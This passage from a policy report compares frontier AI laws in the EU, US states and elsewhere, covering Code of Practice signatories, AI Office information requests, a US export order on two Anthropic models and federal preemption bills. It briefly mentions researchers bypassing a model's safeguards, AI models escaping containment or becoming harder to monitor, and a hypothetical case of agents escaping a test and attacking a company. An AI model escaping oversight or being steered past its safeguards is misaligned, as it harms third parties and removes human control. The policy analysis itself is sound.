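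xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies which decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. For xAI this applies to transparency and copyright, where it must show in some other way that it complies. The company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). Meta has the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed, so its refusal changed only how it has to prove that it meets them.

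No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the current list. The hypothetical Chinese developer could still sign. It would then not need to design its own way to prove compliance to a regulator it has never dealt with, but it would be committed to giving that regulator detailed reports on its models.

The European laboratory probably has the most to gain from signing, because it can copy a ready-made set of measures, including a form for model documentation. A company with $5 billion in revenue can afford lawyers to design an alternative. Signing also carries a risk, because the AI Office can check a signatory's public promises one by one and see where it falls short.

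### What the AI Office asked for

The first information requests under the AI Act, dated 24 August 2026, are the best evidence of what a regulator expects a developer to have ready. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign AI developers in the EU, found that they demanded more than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

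Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what happens to outside safety recommendations, and how developers monitor a model's use after release. According to Mondaq (2026), the requests reportedly went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly to find out what they do when a model breaches containment.

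The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required training summary or had ignored its informal questions. Many summaries had been sketchy until then. A company that does not answer a formal request gets another one, and after that it risks a fine.

The requests suggest that small developers are most likely to neglect the lighter duties. The Commission could easily make a case against a laboratory that spent months arguing about whether its model poses systemic risk but forgot to fill in the training summary.

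In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company could not answer questions like these with a framework it never updates.

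Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute use and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter. None of the three imagined developers would have to prove its training compute unless the Office looked into it.

### Delaying or withholding products by region

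A company can also avoid a difficult rule by not selling where the rule applies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their chatbots to the public in China.

Delay is more common in Europe. Meta launched Muse, an agent for tasks such as shopping and booking trips, in September 2026. It reached the UK in late November, after Meta revised the terms of use in talks with the British competition regulator and made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the data regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch in December. The British terms leave Meta liable for more of the agent's mistakes than the American terms do, according to Bambridge's *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (2026).

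The EU AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it did not cause the delay there. The changes concerned consumers' contracts, so a company with complete and correct AI Act paperwork might have waited just as long.

Open-weight models are harder to keep out of a market. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, it refused to license the image-processing models to companies and individuals based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products built on them. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a clear exclusion like this would shift the developer's duties to anyone, including a European customer, who then put the model on the EU market in a product.

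As of October, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Publishing them would reduce Meta's EU documentation duties only if the model posed no systemic risk. That would be hard for Meta to argue, because it says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude.

### The US directive on two Anthropic models

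The clearest case of a government rule that no product design could satisfy is a US order from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

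CSIS summarises this as a directive that blocked access for non-US citizens. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it more precisely as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that certain exports need a licence. The letter covered foreign people everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

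The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to get it to identify software flaws. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

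On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though access to Mythos 5 remained limited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new automated filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government expanded access to its most capable models before release.

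In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including its Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the order did little for security while it lasted. Anthropic is an interested party, but the Commerce Department's AI centre also tested its filter and agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software is not an export. It also notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between Anthropic and the government a fragile truce.

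It is less clear that this was a true conflict of laws. The EU AI Act does not require developers to keep selling a model, so switching one off does not break it. Customers lost a service, but Anthropic did not have to disobey one regulator to obey another.

Anthropic could have faced that choice a few weeks later. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. A European official is a foreign person, so under a letter like the one of 12 June, Anthropic would need an American licence to grant that access. Without one, it would break either US export law or the AI Act. Foreign safety testers, such as the British government institute that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, would face the same barrier.

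The US company in the example faces the same risk and can do little about it except prepare to distinguish users by nationality at short notice. The two developers outside the United States face less risk, although the government's reasoning could also apply to other companies' models.

### Chinese content rules and requests from abroad

China's rules require a public chatbot to refuse certain questions, including ones that challenge the political system. No EU or American frontier law requires a model to answer those questions. A developer can therefore comply with both sets of rules by offering a filtered service in China and a different version elsewhere, though it then has to maintain both.

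The refusals are harder to limit to China when they are trained into the weights. If the Chinese developer trains its model to repeat official positions and then publishes the weights, the model will behave the same way in Paris and Seoul. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to consider the manipulation of large populations, so such a developer might have to assess the same behaviour that helped its model pass its tests in China. The Commission has not said whether it would treat political slant as manipulation of this kind. The developer could avoid the problem by training the behaviour out of the published version, at some expense.

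Requests for information create a more serious conflict. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office can demand documents from any developer on the EU market and fine it for refusing. If Chinese officials withheld approval, a developer in China that is on the EU market would have to break one law or the other. It could reduce the risk by preparing its EU documentation in advance and keeping a copy with its EU representative, but it could not anticipate every question the Office might ask.

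### Disclosure and trade secrets

Companies often object that transparency rules force them to give away trade secrets. Disclosure does hurt them, but it seldom creates a legal conflict, because the secrets usually belong to the company, which is free to reveal them. A conflict can arise when the information belongs to somebody else, such as a data supplier that made the developer sign a confidentiality agreement.

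The laws limit public disclosure in different ways. The American states let developers publish redacted versions of their frameworks, and much of the documentation the EU requires goes only to the authorities. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, but KPMG found no matching provision in New York's act. An incident report sent to both states is therefore exempt only in California, unless New York's general exemptions also cover it.

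The sharpest dispute is over the summary of training content that the EU requires, because companies that train on similar material regard their choice of data as a competitive advantage. Companies that publish too little detail could comply, but are taking a legal risk to protect a commercial interest.

### Does the strictest rule become the global one?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules that occurs when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make different products. There is some evidence of this effect in AI, where nearly all the leading American developers have signed the EU's Code. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no company will train a separate one for Europe, so the tests and security measures that the Code requires also protect users elsewhere. US policy had a similar effect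 in June, when a filter built to satisfy American officials changed Fable 5 for customers in every country.

New York rewrote its law within a few months to match California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this the "Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*.

New York's change, however, removed the bar on risky releases and brought its law in line with the milder one on most points. New York did keep its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has since required yearly audits, which neither of the other two states has done.

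CSIS doubts that the similarities between the EU and state rules come from Brussels, since both drew on Biden's 2023 executive order. On its account, the rules are also alike because a small community of people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the EU's Code. The same few companies lobbied everywhere.

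Companies also keep many differences between jurisdictions where it is easy to do so. Meta gives British users of Muse better terms than American users. xAI accepted one chapter of the Code and refused two. The EU's lower compute threshold has not spread to Korea or to any American state.

Developers therefore seem to follow the strict rule outside its own jurisdiction when it concerns the model itself, such as how they test it or guard its weights. They mostly follow rules about contracts, notices, deadlines and launch dates only where those rules apply, because they can vary these by country without retraining the model. Audits could have local or wider effects, because only Illinois requires them but anyone in Brussels or Seoul will be able to read the published summaries.

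## Mutual recognition and federal preemption

Governments can reduce duplicate duties in two ways. One government can recognise another's rules, so that a developer that complies with one set is treated as complying with both. Alternatively, a higher authority can replace many rules with one, as Congress does when it preempts state law. By early December 2026, neither had happened to any of the frontier laws.

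### Recognition clauses

California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as meeting the state's reporting rule, but violates California law if it then breaks that standard. Illinois can likewise treat compliance with an equivalent federal standard as compliance with its own law. New York based its amended act on California's and appears to have kept this mechanism.

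These clauses have had no effect so far because there is no federal standard for reporting frontier AI incidents. California's clause covers incident reports but not safety frameworks or transparency reports, and it recognises only federal standards. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, but SB 53 does not do this.

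The Code would be an awkward substitute for California's reporting rule because its deadlines are longer in the most urgent cases. If people were still in imminent danger, a report could meet the Code's deadline but miss California's.

The EU AI Act does not treat compliance with a foreign AI law as compliance with its own requirements. Testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU can assess high-risk systems, but they apply the EU's requirements. A model developer that has not signed the EU's Code of Practice could send the AI Office its Californian safety framework as evidence, but the Office would still judge it by EU standards. Korea exempts some operators that comply with other Korean laws, but its Act has no such exemption for compliance with foreign laws.

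### Agreement on how to govern, not on what

Differences in scope are the main obstacle to wider recognition. CSIS listed the obligations in nine frameworks, then compared which companies, models and harms each framework covers. One of the nine is a proposal by Anthropic, which CSIS chose over other companies' internal frameworks because Anthropic wrote it as advice to legislators.

All nine require the same basic steps, but they differ on scope in four ways:

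- **Companies:** California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given duties to operators of computing clusters as well as developers.
- **Models:** A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year.
- **Risks:** The EU adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights to the American list.
- **Size of harm:** The current state bills set a high threshold of casualties or financial damage, while the EU also counts harm to rights, infrastructure and the environment.

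The agreement among the nine texts is less impressive than it looks because six of them are American state bills, and CSIS notes that the later ones moved towards SB 53 after California settled on it. The comparison leaves out Korea and China. It also describes the state laws as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller developers have lighter duties under them.

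California could accept most EU risk assessments without losing much, because the EU covers more models and more harms. The EU could not do the same for California. For example, a developer whose model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53, so the EU would have no Californian compliance to recognise.

### Executive action against state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The Trump administration then tried to limit those laws without new legislation.

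Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cuts off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws count as "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, as arguing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court has ruled on the administration's case against Colorado's 2024 law, because the legislature replaced the law first.

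In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

The executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new models before release. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and hesitated over whether to make it mandatory. Because the process is voluntary, it can't replace the state laws. California could in principle recognise federal guidance that came out of it, but only if that guidance set standards for reporting incidents.

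### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate the models' use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its rules for frontier models used the states' thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

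The draft would preempt more than the frontier laws. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would displace. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

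After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors reworked the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI in three areas: transparency, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive. The summary mentions no three-year limit. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a state could argue that a ban on "new" obligations does not cover laws already in force.

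In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

### How the federal definitions would change the hard cases

The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the states' revenue test with a test of revenue and spending over the previous three years. A large frontier developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A "very large" one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

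The bill also changes which harms count. In U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the states' list. The results differ from the state laws in several of the hard cases:

| Case | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act |
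|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earned $100 million in each of the last three years; frontier model | Lighter duties | Large developer |
| Retail group with $20 billion in annual revenue and $400 million of AI spending in three years; frontier model | Large developer | Lighter duties |
| Thief copies a frontier model's weights but has not used them | Not a critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
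| Agents escape a test and attack another company; nobody hurt | Reportable only if the deception clause applies | Critical safety incident |
| Criminals direct a model that helps them build a tool for attacking hospitals | Probably not a catastrophic risk | Can be a catastrophic risk |
| Very capable hacking model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill handles the incidents of 2026 much better than the state laws do, but not small, dangerous models. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

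Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its own framework.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on that ground. It is unclear whether this limit would prevent another order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, because the government could describe such an order as ordinary export control.

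### Where the proposals stand after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Bills from the current Congress lapse when the new one meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Effect on the state frontier laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding limits | In force; no ruling that overturns a state AI law |
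| Trade Commission statement | Claims that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Proposed |
| Executive order of June 2026 | None | In force; voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Replaces them for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act has taken over its frontier rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Replaces them, with no time limit in the summary | In committee; Trahan wants stronger state laws to stand |
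| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Lets states go further | Outline published on 19 November |

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

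The main dispute is now whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which stops them only from requiring less. Trahan called for "floor preemption" on 19 November. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

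A floor is simple to apply only if someone can rank the laws by how well they protect people. Suppose a state covered models above 10^25 operations but required only a short yearly report from their developers. Its law would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act but require less of each developer. The result would depend on whether a court compared the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

A federal floor also gives companies less reason to support a bill, since they would still face stricter state laws. President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto power to favour light regulation. The White House has wanted preemption from the start, so Trump will probably be reluctant to sign a bill that leaves stricter state laws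 in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws that serve as a national standard until Congress writes one. New York and Illinois have more or less done this by copying California's definitions. The Massachusetts bill that CSIS examined follows the same model.

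The weakness of this approach is that any state can depart from it. Michigan's bill would use different thresholds, and Illinois added an audit that California had rejected. A company that helped shape the first law would also gain a great deal if every other state copied that law, including its gaps.

### One standard or several

The arguments for one standard are lower costs and clearer rules. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government), Obernolte and Trahan argue that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", so protection should not depend on where someone lives. A single regulator could also settle questions that now have no common answer, such as which operations count towards training compute.

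The savings for frontier developers would be modest at present, because the three state laws are nearly identical. State laws on hiring, credit and other uses differ far more and affect many more companies, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in place. The stronger argument is that a dozen states could eventually adopt a dozen definitions of a frontier model, which would be a real burden.

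Part of the case for several standards is that states can try out rules before Congress considers them. Illinois required yearly audits before any federal bill did, and the Great American AI Act borrowed its verification organisations from laws in Virginia and Connecticut, according to CSIS. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general sent Congress a letter in November 2025 urging it not to block state AI laws.

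Having several laws also protects people if one definition fails. The attack on Hugging Face arguably fell outside most of California's definition of an incident, but it fit the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. If California's definition had been the only one in the world, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack to anyone. But this argument supports keeping laws that differ, since three states with the same definition have the same gaps. A federal floor with the FRONTIER Act's wider definitions would protect people better than the current state laws, and would still let states cover smaller models that Congress missed.

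### International proposals

The EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the elections have weakened Trump's resistance. Summarizing Financial Times reporting, Uuk writes that the Commission is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects talks with the new Congress to take time. Canada has separately proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which three civil society groups want the EU to support.

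Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Neither the EU nor Britain has published a definition of the models its agreement would cover. The Compact's themes mostly concern how to govern AI, a subject on which CSIS already found agreement, at least among American and European texts. The Seoul commitments of 2024 avoided the harder question of which models to cover by letting each company set its own risk thresholds. A similar pact could be easier to sign, but the developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would still have safety duties under EU law and none under Korean or Californian law.
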